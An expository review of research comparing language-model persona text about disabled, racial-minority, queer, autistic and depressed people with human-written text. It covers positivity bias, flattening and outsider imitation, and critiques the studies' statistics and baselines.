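A word that appears 200 times in one collection and 20 times in the other has a z-score of about 9.8. A word that appears ten times in one and once in the other has the same ratio but a z-score of only 2.2, because a few chance uses could have produced the difference. The full method also corrects for rare words. Bombieri and colleagues set the threshold at 1.96. With thousands of words to test, some will pass that threshold by luck, so scores close to 2 mean little.

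Their main lists include only words that EmoLex links to an emotion. The top eight on each side were:

| More typical of generated posts | z-score | More typical of Reddit posts | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| share | 19.06 | job | 10.22 |
| community | 17.06 | pain | 9.11 |
| unique | 10.97 | school | 8.76 |
| inclusion | 10.70 | disabled | 7.73 |
| love | 10.51 | worse | 7.13 |
| journey | 10.39 | bad | 7.10 |
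| excited | 9.64 | doctor | 6.92 |
| grateful | 9.34 | vision | 6.62 |

The first two generated words are weaker evidence than their scores suggest, because the models were partly repeating their instructions. Most of the prompts asked the model to share something, and one mentioned "the community". In the Reddit list, "ill" comes just below the words in the table, but some of those cases are probably "I'll". The full list contains "dont" and "didnt", which means that the apostrophes were removed before the words were counted.

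The other words in the generated posts are harder to attribute to the prompts, none of which asked for a journey or for gratitude. The Reddit list has "money", "unemployed", "lawyer" and "homeless" further down, and the full list includes "insurance", "rent" and "ssdi", an American disability benefit. The models wrote about accessibility and inclusion as causes to support, while the Reddit users wrote about how the lack of them affects a person's income.

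The full lists in Bombieri and colleagues' appendix also show a difference unrelated to emotion. Words such as "she", "he", "told", "said", "because" and "years" are strongly typical of the Reddit posts. People need these words to explain what a doctor said to them and how long something has been going on. The generated posts use "everyone", "world" and "today" more often, as well as "Alex", which has a z-score of 14.24. Reddit users rarely introduce themselves by name, so any name would stand out, but the models evidently used this one repeatedly.

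Bombieri and colleagues also describe a typical plot in the generated posts, in which a challenge leads to growth and then to acceptance. Gemini's autistic persona begins with loud noises and bright lights, then says it is "incredibly proud" of its unique talents, and ends by calling for a more inclusive world. Mixtral's persona with depression has learned the importance of self-care and come to appreciate the resilience of the human spirit. Many of the Reddit posts have no uplifting turn. One autistic writer is constantly close to a meltdown and wants to be left alone. A blind writer recalls hating the other blind pupils at school and realises that this was really self-hatred. The researchers identified the challenge-to-acceptance plot by reading and don't report how many posts follow it.

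### Disabled and generic personas

The extended study also includes 1,080 posts by a persona described only as "a person". These posts show whether the models wrote differently when a prompt mentioned disability.

The generic posts were also almost all positive, and almost none showed signs of depression. The cheerfulness is therefore part of how these models write social media posts in general, probably as a result of post-training, rather than a special treatment of disabled people. But the generic posts largely lacked the plot of challenge, growth and acceptance, and tended to describe a single pleasant day.

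All three models used fewer words that EmoLex links to joy and anticipation, and more that it links to sadness, when the persona was disabled. Bombieri and colleagues read this as a negative association underneath the praise. But EmoLex also links emotions to the names of conditions, including "blindness", "palsy" and "depression". Just mentioning the condition given in the prompt would raise a model's sadness count, so the result may be weak evidence of the models' attitudes.

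The difference in topics is more convincing. Hiking, photography, sourdough, travel and sunsets were typical of the generic personas' posts, while accessibility, inclusion, barriers and strength were typical of the disabled personas' posts. Bombieri and colleagues also found that work and careers were more typical of the generic personas, but the evidence for this is weaker. The highest-scoring words in their "Work and Career" group are "wait", "status" and "relevant", while "career" itself scored only 2.32. "Status" was in one of the generic prompts, and "wait" probably comes from phrases like "can't wait to meet you all". "Insert" and "eg" were also typical of the generic posts, which suggests that some contained blanks for the user to fill in, and "profession" may have come from those.

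If the finding about work holds, the generated posts show the reverse of what disabled people wrote. "Job" was the emotion-linked word that most strongly distinguished the Reddit posts from those generated for disabled characters. Disabled people on Reddit often wrote about finding, losing or being unable to do a job, while the disabled characters in the generated posts rarely had one.

A survey task produced a gloomier picture of disability. In *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling* (2025), four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, filled in a questionnaire 200 times each as a person living in the United States. None of the 800 imaginary people reported a disability. Their average life satisfaction was between 7.4 and 8.06, depending on the model, compared with 5.96 in a real survey. Bombieri and colleagues report that when the prompt specified "a person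 with a disability", the answers shifted towards less education, lower income and lower life satisfaction. Disabled people do have lower incomes on average, so the direction isn't wrong in itself. But a model can describe a disabled person as proud and grateful in a post and as poor and dissatisfied on a form, so a study of only one kind of text would miss one of these portrayals.

### Why praise can harm

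Disabled critics already called uplifting stories like these "inspiration porn", meaning the portrayal of disabled people mainly to motivate an audience that isn't disabled. The Australian comedian and activist Stella Young made the term widely known in a 2012 article and a 2014 talk called "I'm not your inspiration, thank you very much". Young also edited Ramp Up, a website for disabled people that, according to the Victorian Government, criticised the habit of stereotyping them.

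One objection to praising disabled people is that the praise reveals what the speaker expected. Congratulating a blind woman on getting to work implies that staying at home would have been normal for her. Another is that admiration can take the place of help. If a wheelchair user's post celebrates her determination in getting up the steps of the town hall, readers can admire her without doing anything about the steps. Bombieri and colleagues argue more generally that society praises disabled people's efforts when it should be removing the barriers that make them necessary. Stories of triumph are also hard on people who haven't triumphed, because if disability normally leads to growth, someone who is still exhausted after ten years seems to have failed.

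Generated text can also praise disabled people while underrating their abilities. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT assessed two CVs that were identical except that one mentioned disability. ChatGPT often added excessively positive remarks about the CV that mentioned it, while subtly playing down the candidate's experience.

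Larger models than the three in the Reddit comparison produce similar material when they write about disabled people. For *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 2,820 conversations between hiring managers about job candidates. They looked for eight kinds of harm, including inspiration porn, which they defined as admiring someone mainly for a marginalised identity or the hardship that goes with it. At least one of the eight appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates. This figure is less striking than it sounds because the threshold for harm is low. For example, GPT-4.1's remark that "with the right tools" candidates can be as productive as anyone else counts as a harm. A more informative result is that inspiration porn and tokenism (valuing someone mainly as a representative of a group) rose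 by 10–51% when the candidate also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste. The conversations are evidence of how models portray disabled people, but they aren't stand-in text because they aren't written in disabled people's voices.

Nearly all the generated posts are positive, compared with nearly half of the Reddit posts. Positive posts are not harmful in themselves. Disability pride is disabled people's own movement, a real woman who writes that she is proud of being deaf has chosen to say so, and Bombieri and colleagues accept that some people like to be seen as models of resilience. But a council that read the generated posts to learn what disabled residents need would find a lot of gratitude and very little about practical problems such as rent. The researchers didn't ask disabled readers whether they found the posts insulting, dull or acceptable, which they name as a limitation.

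### Choosing a fair human baseline

All of these comparisons use Reddit as the standard, but there is good reason to doubt that it is a fair one. People often go to a forum because something has gone wrong. According to their own descriptions, the forums are places to share experiences and make friends, and Bombieri and colleagues point out that none is specifically for complaints. But "anyone", "advice", "wondering" and "vent" are typical of the Reddit posts, which suggests that many of the writers wanted help or sympathy. A few may not have been disabled, since the researchers could not exclude bots and impostors.

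The selection rule narrows the sample further, to posts from disability forums that mention the writer's own disability or illness. A deaf man's post about sourdough on a baking forum would be excluded. So the 53% can't be an estimate of how disabled people feel, or even of how they usually write online. The extended paper goes too far when it concludes from these posts that disabled people "find themselves living very negative experiences".

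The models, by contrast, were prompted to write introductions, and most people who introduce themselves to strangers try to make a good impression. The prompts also specified "social media" without naming a site. The models filled their posts with hashtags such as #DisabilityPride and #InclusionMatters, which would be out of place on Reddit but normal on Instagram. Disabled people's own introductions on Instagram might be nearly as cheerful.

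The published figures allow a partial check on this. One of the six activities was asking the community a question, which is much closer to what people do on Reddit, and each model wrote 60 such posts. Only one of GPT-4o-mini's 360 posts failed to score as positive, so at least 59 of its 60 questions were positive. Gemini had 13 posts that failed to score as positive, and even if all of them were questions, 47 of its 60 questions (78%) were still positive. Asking the models to request advice was therefore not enough to make them sound like people who ask for advice on Reddit. The check is only partial because these prompts also asked for an introduction.

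The models' age and size also limit the study, and the researchers ran Mixtral in a compressed form because of their hardware. In another study using Reddit, generated comments were angrier than real ones, so generated text isn't always cheerful.

The fair baseline depends on what the generated text is meant to replace. Reddit posts are the right standard if someone wants to fill a disability forum with generated members, or to study such a forum without reading it, and by that standard these three models failed badly with these prompts. A charity that wants short profiles of deaf people for its newsletter would need to compare them with what deaf people would write for a newsletter, and the study provides no evidence on that. No collection of posts can serve as the standard for how disabled people write in general.

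A better-matched study could give disabled people the same prompts as the models. Volunteers who know they are writing for researchers may be more guarded than people on a forum, and some might have a chatbot write for them, but at least the people and the models would be given the same task. Another option is to keep the Reddit posts and change the prompts to include the forum's name and a short summary of the writer's situation. This would be cheaper, but the summary would largely determine what the model writes about. A model told that the writer has just lost her job will write about losing a job, so the comparison could test its tone but not its choice of subject.

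The study also needs posts by people who aren't disabled. Bombieri and colleagues left these out because such people rarely mention the fact, which makes their posts hard to identify. Without them, nobody can separate what the models do to disabled people from what they do to everyone. Let G stand for the average tone of generated posts and A for that of authored posts, with d for disabled and n for non-disabled writers or personas. The part of the gap that is specific to disability is

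(G_d − G_n) − (A_d − A_n).

The study reports G_d, G_n and A_d, but not A_n, the share of comparable posts by non-disabled people that are positive. Suppose that 98% of generated disabled posts, 99% of generated generic posts and 47% of disabled people's own posts are positive. If A_n were 50%, the result would be −1 − (−3) = 2 points, and the models would be making both groups' posts too positive by about the same amount. If A_n were 85%, the result would be −1 − (−38) = 37 points, and the models would have erased a large real difference between the two groups' posts.

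Disabled readers should judge the posts without knowing which ones a model wrote, because they would notice errors that checking against a word list would miss, such as a blind character using a cane in a way that no blind person would. The authored posts should also come from many people, one post each, so that researchers can compare the variation within each set as well as the averages.

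## Comparisons for race, sexuality, autism and depression

Research on race comes close to having the matched study that disability still lacks. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people and models the same six questions and included white people as a comparison group. As with disability, the generated text was more cheerful than the authored text. It also emphasised race and ancestry, which rarely stood out in what people wrote about themselves. The evidence for sexuality, autism and depression is weaker, and two of the studies have no authored text for comparison.

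### The same questions for people and models

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues recruited 141 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The questions covered a general self-description, aspirations, defining traits, an average day, core values and skills. The survey's introduction did not mention AI, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting. They removed 15 people whose answers a detection program flagged as AI-generated, which left 756 answers from 126 people: 28 Black, 26 Asian, 23 white, 22 American Indian or Alaska Native, 21 Hispanic, and six multiracial or other.

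GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, all from 2024, then wrote counterparts for each person from prompts with four levels of detail. The first prompt gave only the person's race. The second added age, the third gender, and the fourth a fuller profile including occupation and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas (126 people × three models × four levels) and, with six answers from each, 9,072 texts.

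The participants' answers were probably short paragraphs, similar to the five or six sentences that the models had to write, although the paper states that participants had to write at least 500 words per question. Six answers of that length come to 3,000 words, and the survey had a 30-minute limit, so participants would have had to write 100 words a minute. An earlier version of the paper, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2025), reproduces the survey form, where "Min. 500 Words" appears once, above all six questions. If 500 words was the minimum for the whole set, each answer needed only about 83 words, which is feasible in half an hour. The one human answer printed in the paper has 65 words.

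The prompt in the same appendix is a bigger problem because it included the instruction "Your post must reflect your persona strongly." The human participants got no such instruction, and in the race-only condition the models' personas specified nothing but race. Some of the racial language therefore comes from the models following the instruction. But the models got the same prompt for white personas, so the instruction alone can't explain why they treated those personas differently from the others.

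### Marked words

In linguistics, a marked form departs from an assumed default, as "male nurse" does from "nurse". Narayanan Venkit and colleagues called a word marked for a group if it was significantly more common in that group's texts than in white people's. They listed the marked words for generated and human-written texts separately.

Suppose a word appears c₁ times among the N₁ words of one group's texts and c₂ times among the N₂ words of the white texts. In the full collection of P words, it appears p times. The score is

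z = [ln((c₁ + p) / (N₁ + P − c₁ − p)) − ln((c₂ + p) / (N₂ + P − c₂ − p))] / √(1/(c₁ + p) + 1/(c₂ + p)).

This is a fuller version of the z-score from the disability comparison, with the same threshold of 1.96. Adding p to both counts pulls every word towards equal use, so a rare word needs stronger evidence to reach the threshold.

For example, suppose there are five groups with 10,000 words each. "Heritage" appears 40 times in the Hispanic texts, five times in the white texts and 60 times overall. The numerator is ln(100/59,900) − ln(65/59,935), or about 0.43, and the denominator is about 0.16. The score is 2.7, so the word is marked. Without the added p, the score would have been 4.4. A word that appears four times in the Hispanic texts and nowhere else scores only 1.1, so a favourite dish mentioned four times by a single persona wouldn't be marked.

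These are the first five marked words in the published lists:

| Group | Generated text | Authored text |
|---|---|---|
| Black | black, african, atlanta, community, resilience | skills, home, before, large, analytical |
| American Indian | ancestor, land, generations, traditions, indian | learn, helping, business, world, festival |
| Asian | asian, cultural, parents, heritage, american | learning, goal, math, patient, believe |
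| Hispanic | latino, hispanic, abuela, spanish, latina | technical, science, lord, god, start |
| White | white, pretty, midwest, hiking, kids | we, husband, home, keep, big |

("Abuela" is Spanish for grandmother.) The only racial term in the authored lists is "native", among American Indian participants, even though the survey had asked people for their race shortly before they described themselves.

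The authored lists do not reliably represent the groups, though. Only 21 Hispanic people took part, so one or two devout participants could have put "god" on the list. Real people's words can also be stereotypical. The marked words for the Asian participants, for example, include "math" and "anime".

Extra ethnic vocabulary persisted even when more detailed prompts gave the models other material to use. With the full profile, the white personas' marked words included "bakery", "clients" and "editor", while the Hispanic list still had "latino", "roots" and "abuela". The test picks out only words that differ between groups, so the Hispanic personas may also have discussed their jobs. The vocabulary also varied by model. Gemini's list for Asian personas included "boba" and "kdrama", while GPT-4o's included "sanfrancisco" and "fusion".

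*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found some of the same words, including "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for non-white ones. Prompts that used names, an interview format or both reduced the share of personas containing such words, so the vocabulary depends partly on how the researcher identifies the person. Using only a racial label seems to work particularly badly.

One example in the preprint is a Black woman in her early fifties who manages engineering projects. She wrote that she was a single parent of five who volunteered as a patient advocate and spent too much time in doctors' offices. Given her full profile, GPT-4o wrote about resilience and often being the only woman and person of colour in the room. She may well have had that experience, but the model's version could describe thousands of women. It mentions neither the children nor the illness, which no demographic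 profile would have revealed.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call the overall pattern "algorithmic othering", where othering means treating people as fundamentally unlike oneself. They argue that models make minority identities "hypervisible but less authentic". The word counts support "hypervisible" well, but "less authentic" rests more on the researchers' own interpretation, since they did not ask members of the groups to judge the texts.

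### Tone and variety

The researchers scored tone from −1 to 1 with RoBERTa, a neural network that takes context into account instead of looking up words in a list. They measured variety by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between these lists. The variety figures below for generated text come from the race-only prompts.

| Group | Tone, generated | Tone, authored | Variety, generated | Variety, authored |
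|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.81 | 0.55 | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| American Indian | 0.72 | 0.53 | 1.101 | 1.905 |
| Asian | 0.74 | 0.66 | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| Hispanic | 0.81 | 0.48 | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| White | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.684 | 1.917 |

The gap in tone is widest for Hispanic personas, at 0.33. But the models also made white people sound more positive, by 0.18, which is more than half of that gap. Subtracting the white gap, which wasn't possible in the disability comparison, leaves 0.15 for Hispanic personas, 0.08 for Black ones and 0.01 for American Indian ones. For Asian personas the result is −0.10, so the models exaggerated their cheerfulness less than they did for white people. These figures are rough, since each group had only 21 to 28 people. They suggest that most of the excess cheerfulness comes from a general tendency of these models, which is stronger for some minorities.

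*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) found a shift in the same direction. On a word-based happiness scale, generated answers averaged 5.99 and human answers 5.60.

The result for variety is more worrying, because race-only prompts reduced it much less for white personas than for the others. Some loss was inevitable, since every Hispanic persona, for example, started from the same description, while the authored texts came from 21 different people. The white personas also shared one description, yet their texts were only 12% less varied than those written by white people. The loss was 26% for Black personas and 40–42% for the other three groups.

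(The published scores can't come from the formula printed in the paper, which has a maximum of only slightly more than 1 for a large set of texts. They appear to be doubled. If so, the percentages are unaffected.)

The study's other measures deserve less weight. Surprisal, which is how far each sentence moves on from the one before, was 1.267 for full-profile personas and 1.276 for people. The difference is statistically significant but less than 1%, and with thousands of texts even a trivial difference can be significant. With race-only prompts the figure was 1.165, so a fuller profile removed almost all of the difference on this measure.

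"Novelty" was higher in the generated texts, at 0.314 against 0.105 with full profiles. The formula measures how far a group's variety differs from that of the whole collection, so a group can score highly because its texts are all alike. Complexity shows the largest gap, 1.717 against 0.656, but the printed formula has a maximum of 1, so it is hard to tell what those numbers mean.

### Queer characters in ordinary conversations

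Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025), in *Unequal Voices*, used deliberately bland prompts, such as a friend asking the model's character about plans for the holidays. When Gemma 3 played a cis man (one who is not transgender), the character was thinking of a small gathering with his ageing parents. When it played a gay man, the character recalled an aunt asking at Christmas dinner whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". Neither answer is objectionable by itself, but the researchers wanted to know whether such themes kept returning for queer characters.

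Each model generated 18,600 texts in each of five settings: housing, medical appointments, everyday conversation, recommendation letters and work. The models in the revised version of the paper are gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5-35B. In half of the prompts, the model speaks as the person with the stated identity, and only these outputs resemble stand-in text. In the other half, it speaks to or about that person, for instance as a landlord or doctor.

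One test removed all identity terms and trained a simple classifier to guess the group from the remaining words. In Gemma's everyday conversations, it correctly identified 94% of the texts for queer characters, 83% for explicitly non-queer characters such as "straight woman", and 76% for characters with no label. The order was similar in most other settings. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because 20 of the 32 identity phrases in the appendix are queer, and a classifier that favours the most common group in unclear cases will correctly identify more of that group's texts. The paper doesn't mention any correction for this.

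The second test sorted the texts into topics and compared how often each group's texts fell under each topic. Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure used, is 0 when the proportions are identical. Queer texts differed significantly from both other groups in every setting. They had more about pronouns, discrimination and being misgendered, and conversations with queer patients turned disproportionately to sexual health or transition. Some real doctors also turn to these subjects when transgender patients come in about something else, which is known as "trans broken arm syndrome". Recommendation letters shared many more themes across the groups, so identity doesn't come up in every kind of generated text.

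Finally, LGBTQ+ raters read 204 everyday conversations from each of two models, half of them queer, with the identity terms blacked out. Three people rated each text. To estimate how many texts gave the identity away, the researchers assumed that raters would guess evenly when there was no clue. If a share u of the queer texts contains a clue that raters always notice, the share of "queer" votes on those texts should be

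u + (1 − u) / 2.

The estimates of u were 38% for Gemma and 74% for Llama, which correspond to about 69% and 87% of the votes. The full method also used the pattern of agreement among the three raters. Counting "undecided" ratings as non-queer instead of queer barely changed these estimates. By this measure, most of Gemma's queer characters were not recognisably queer, compared with a minority of Llama's.

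All of these comparisons are between generated texts. LGBTQ+ people took part as raters, but nobody asked them to write about their own holidays. A real gay man might also mention an awkward aunt, and the study has no data on how often. Ghosal and colleagues argue that queer characters should have the full range of ordinary experience unless a documented difference in people's lives justifies a departure. That standard is reasonable, but using it to judge whether 38% is too high or too low requires evidence about what queer people talk about.

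### Autistic characters and their colleagues

*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* has no human-written baseline either. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to simulate four students who had until 5 p.m. to agree on a group assignment and submit it. In each run, they added "autistic" to one student's traits, and the other three knew that student was autistic. Each student had the autistic role in 30 of the 120 runs. After every conversation, the researchers asked both characters how it had gone, which produced 890 sets of answers.

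Non-autistic characters reported difficulties in 58.24% of conversations with the autistic student and 43.23% of those with each other. Autistic characters answered yes 75.52% of the time, and non-autistic characters 34.87%, when asked further questions about whether difficulties arose because the other person was, or was not, autistic.

The model's written explanations put most of the problem on the autistic students, describing them as easily overwhelmed and poor at reading social cues, and the others as responsible for being patient with them. This suggests that the 75.52% does not mean the autistic characters blamed their colleagues. Research on real conversations, by contrast, has found that misunderstanding runs in both directions, since non-autistic people often misread autistic people too. An autistic researcher named this the "double empathy problem".

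The autistic characters were also content with their treatment, rating it 9.21 out of 10. They said they had hardly been treated differently (2.18 out of 10), although their colleagues reported treating them differently because of their autism 76.96% of the time. They struggled constantly and were grateful for help, much like the disabled characters in the generated social media posts. The model also often called a student "he" even though the student was explicitly described as non-binary.

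The researchers say they were looking for the model's assumptions, not trying to portray autistic people accurately. Many of the answers they quote describe the character in the third person, so the text only loosely stands in for autistic voices. *As an Autistic Person Myself* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by four of the same researchers, described a "bias paradox" in ChatGPT, whose answers stressed the value of diversity while treating autism as a deficit.

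A model can do better when it has more than a group label. Chiappone, Marocco and Milano (2026), in *Large Language Models as simulative agents for neurodivergent adult psychometric profiles*, had 26 Italian adults answer 29 open-ended questions and complete four questionnaires on traits of autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B read each person's interview and filled in the questionnaires as that person. The models' answers closely matched the person's own on three of the questionnaires but did worse on the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, especially on questions about attention to detail.

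The success is real but narrow. The volunteers came mainly through universities and social media, and they did not need a diagnosis. The models produced scores on a form, which is little evidence of whether they could write as these people do. Like the agents built from 1,052 interviews, these simulations needed input from real people first, who each spent 30 to 40 minutes writing answers.

### Sources of stress in depression

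The oldest and most favourable comparison with authored text is *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity* (Mori, Ignat and colleagues, 2024). It used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, to write 3,120 texts about the main source of stress in a depressed person's life. The prompts specified a man or a woman who was Asian, African American, Hispanic or white. The human baseline was 2,607 answers from an earlier project's survey, which asked patients with depression and psychosis to describe their biggest source of stress. The researchers also tried ChatGPT, but its content filters interfered.

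Eight topics in the generated texts matched topics in the patients' answers: family, work, health, finance, relationships, school, news and unemployment. To check the matches, the researchers measured the similarity between the typical words for each topic. Scores ranged from 0.78 for family to 0.94 for finance. Two sets of random words scored 0.75, so the words for family were barely more similar than random ones.

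Several group patterns also agreed with earlier research on real people. Health and relationships were more prominent for women, school for Asian personas, and money and family for Hispanic ones. GPT-3 got the gender difference in financial stress wrong, attributing it more often to men, while among the patients it was more common in women. The school pattern was correct, but apparently came from a crude association between school pressure and being Asian. The first typical word for the school topic in the generated texts was "asian", followed by "succeed", "expect" and "pressur" (the program cuts off word endings).

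Racism and police violence, immigration status, and the pandemic were topics only in the generated texts. The first two are not necessarily stereotypes, because the samples were very different. Black people wrote 221 of the 2,607 human answers, or 8%, while a quarter of the generated texts had Black personas. A subject that mattered to many of those 221 people might still be too rare in the whole set to form its own topic. Mori and colleagues also cite research linking hostile encounters with the police to depressed mood.

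More seriously, the generated texts never mentioned suicide or self-harm, which real people do mention when writing about depression. The researchers suggest that restrictions on the model may be responsible. If a clinic trained staff or software on these texts, the training would cover plausible everyday worries but omit the most dangerous symptom.

The study complicates the disability result because a model produced gloomy text about believable problems. But this followed from the prompts, which described the person as depressed and asked about stress. Bombieri and colleagues did not specify a mood, and their models nearly always produced happy text. Excess cheerfulness therefore extends to race, including text about white people. None of the studies here tested for it in queer or autistic people by comparing generated text with human-written text.

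| Group | Models | Human baseline | Direction of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mixtral | 1,250 Reddit posts | Generated posts over 96% positive; Reddit posts under half |
| Racial groups in the US | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek v2.5 | 756 answers from 126 people | Generated text more positive, more about race and less varied |
| Queer people | gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3.5-35B | None | Queer characters discuss identity more than non-queer characters do |
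| Autistic people, from a label | GPT-4o-mini | None | Autistic characters struggle more and depend on others |
| Adults with varying autism and ADHD traits, from interviews | GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B | Questionnaires from 26 people | Close match on three of four questionnaires |
| People with depression | GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 2,607 patient answers | Common worries match; racism and immigration added, suicide missing |

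## Why models sound like outsiders and narrow the range of views

Three faults account for much of the difference between generated text and what members of a group write themselves. In outsider imitation, the text resembles what non-members write when they imitate the group more than it resembles what members write. In flattening, generated answers agree with one another more than members' answers do. Essentialising treats one identity as the fixed explanation of what a person thinks, as if a blind woman's opinion about border control had to be about her blindness.

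In *Large language models that replace human participants*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) looked for all three. They argue that outsider imitation and flattening result from how developers train language models, so newer models won't easily overcome them. The evidence mostly supports them on outsider imitation, but they probably blame the wrong part of training for flattening.

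### Members, outsiders and models

Most comparisons are between generated text and text written by members of the group. Wang and colleagues also asked outsiders to imitate members. They chose 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability, and recruited 100 people who had each identity and 100 who didn't (3,200 in all). Everyone answered questions in their own words. For each identity, four models from 2023 (Llama-2-Chat, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4) wrote 100 answers to each question after being told to "speak from the perspective of" someone with that identity.

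One question asked what it is like to be such a person in American society today. Others asked for political opinions on topics where views differ most along the dimension being studied. There were also annotation tasks, such as explaining whether a message is offensive.

Six measures showed whether a model's answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'. Two compared words and two compared meaning. The last two compared scores on a five-point scale, such as how hard an answer makes life sound. Wang and colleagues first deleted phrases like "as a woman", so that the label itself couldn't decide the result. With four models, that makes 24 tests per question. The table counts the tests in which the models were significantly closer to the outsiders:

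| Identity | Living with the identity | Political opinions (two questions) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On political opinions, the models also leaned towards the outsiders for Generation Z (27 of 48) and women (26 of 48). Luck alone would produce about 0.6 such results in 24. But the tests reuse the same answers, so 23 of 24 is much weaker evidence than 23 separate confirmations would be. Wang and colleagues report no equally consistent result for Black or Asian personas, and the highest count is for white people, so the fault isn't closely tied to how marginalised a group is.

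In GPT-4's answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, for example, the character sees the issue differently because of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Blind people can discuss immigration without starting from their blindness, but a sighted person inventing a blind person's view might well start there.

The effect did not appear in the annotation tasks. Members and outsiders gave similar answers on those tasks, so the test had little difference to detect. The result therefore doesn't show that models annotate accurately on a group's behalf.

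The study's "impaired vision" category included colour-blind people, who far outnumber blind people, and this weakens its findings somewhat. If many of the 100 members were colour-blind, their lives would differ from the lives of blind people that outsiders and models imagined.

The other problem is that some participants probably used chatbots. One of the researchers read eight sets of answers and marked those that looked machine-written. For non-binary people, the researcher marked two of the members' answers and six of the outsiders'. For women, the researcher marked none of the members' answers and eight of the outsiders'. Chatbot text among the outsiders' answers makes outsiders look more like models, especially on the two measures that match each generated answer with its nearest human one. For men and Millennials, more of the suspect answers came from members, and Wang and colleagues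 don't report the fault for either identity. This pattern suggests that chatbot answers may have contributed to the finding. But the nearest-match measures account for only eight of the 24 tests, so at least half of the 16 results for non-binary people came from measures that a handful of answers would affect much less.

### How a label calls up outsiders' text

Wang and colleagues argue that models sound like outsiders because web text rarely records who wrote it. A model learns what tends to follow the words "a blind person", and the writer is often someone who is not blind.

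This effect can be strong. Suppose, using invented figures, that blind people write 1% of all online texts and use the phrase "blind person" in one text out of 50, while sighted people use it in one out of 1,000. In a sample of 100,000 texts, blind people wrote 1,000, of which 20 contain the phrase, and sighted people wrote 99,000, of which 99 contain it. Blind people therefore wrote only 17% of the texts with the phrase, even though they use it 20 times as often. Their other 980 texts, about football, recipes or immigration, have no label, so a model can't connect them with blindness.

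Even though white people are a large group, outsiders can also write most of the text that mentions them, because white people seldom remark on their own race. Suppose white people write 60% of all texts and mention "a white person" in one out of 10,000, while everyone else does so in one out of 1,000. White people would then have written six of every 46 texts containing the phrase, or 13%. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that this is why white personas had the highest count, but they did not examine any training data.

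If the explanation is right, names should work better than labels, because a person's name often appears beside their own writing. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, using two names for each of four groups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men). The answers for Black women and Black men often moved closer to those given by members of these groups, though a gap remained, and Llama-2 was an exception for Black men. Names helped less for white people. Wang and colleagues also changed the instruction to "Speak exactly like you are" the named person, which could have contributed, but in a separate check on one question, similar changes of wording made little difference except with GPT-3.5.

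Names don't work for the two marginalised groups in the table, since no surname indicates that someone is blind or non-binary. Names also carry assumptions. A model writing as Darnell Pierre writes as the kind of Black man Americans expect to have that name, but many Black men have names like Connor Miller.

### A narrower range of answers

Flattening was more widespread than outsider imitation. All four models gave less varied answers than group members did, for nearly every identity and on nearly all of four measures of diversity. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. When they wrote as non-binary people, the models often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. The non-binary participants' accounts were more complicated, and one participant uses "both he/him and they/them pronouns".

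As with the racial personas, part of this loss was inevitable, because every generated answer started from the same label. Wang and colleagues tested whether raising the temperature, the setting that makes unlikely words more likely, would help. They ran GPT-4 at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. It matched people in its share of unusual words and word pairs only at 1.4, when it was also producing nonsense such as "cutramTes", and it still fell short on the other three measures.

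Raising the temperature is a poor way to widen the range of views because temperature acts on each token separately. To express an unusual opinion, a model has to make many word choices that fit together. A higher temperature makes every odd choice more likely, including those that don't fit the rest of the text.

### The training loss as a suspect

Wang and colleagues blame flattening on the loss, the number that training tries to lower. They say losses such as cross-entropy reward a model for producing the likelier text and so discourage a range of answers. The claim about reward is true of any single piece of text, but it doesn't follow that these losses discourage variety.

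Suppose that members of a group hold three views in the proportions 60%, 30% and 10%. Write p for the true share of each view and q for the probability that the model gives it. The average cross-entropy loss is

loss = −Σ p ln q,

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Three possible models compare as follows:

| Model's split | Average loss | Chance that two answers agree |
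|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0.90 | 46% |
| 90/8/2 | 1.21 | 82% |
| 100/0/0 | infinite | 100% |

Cross-entropy loss penalises flattening because it is always lowest when a model reproduces the group's true split of views. A model that exaggerates the majority view does a little better on the 60% of texts that express it and much worse on the rest. If a model gives no probability to a view that someone holds, its loss is infinite.

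*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) turns this point into a theorem. It measures diversity by the chance that two answers agree, as in the last column of the table, and proves that the difference between a model's figure and the true one can't exceed the square root of the model's excess loss. The difference must therefore approach zero as the excess loss does. In the example, the 90/8/2 model has an excess loss of 0.31, whose square root is 0.56, and the actual difference is 0.36.

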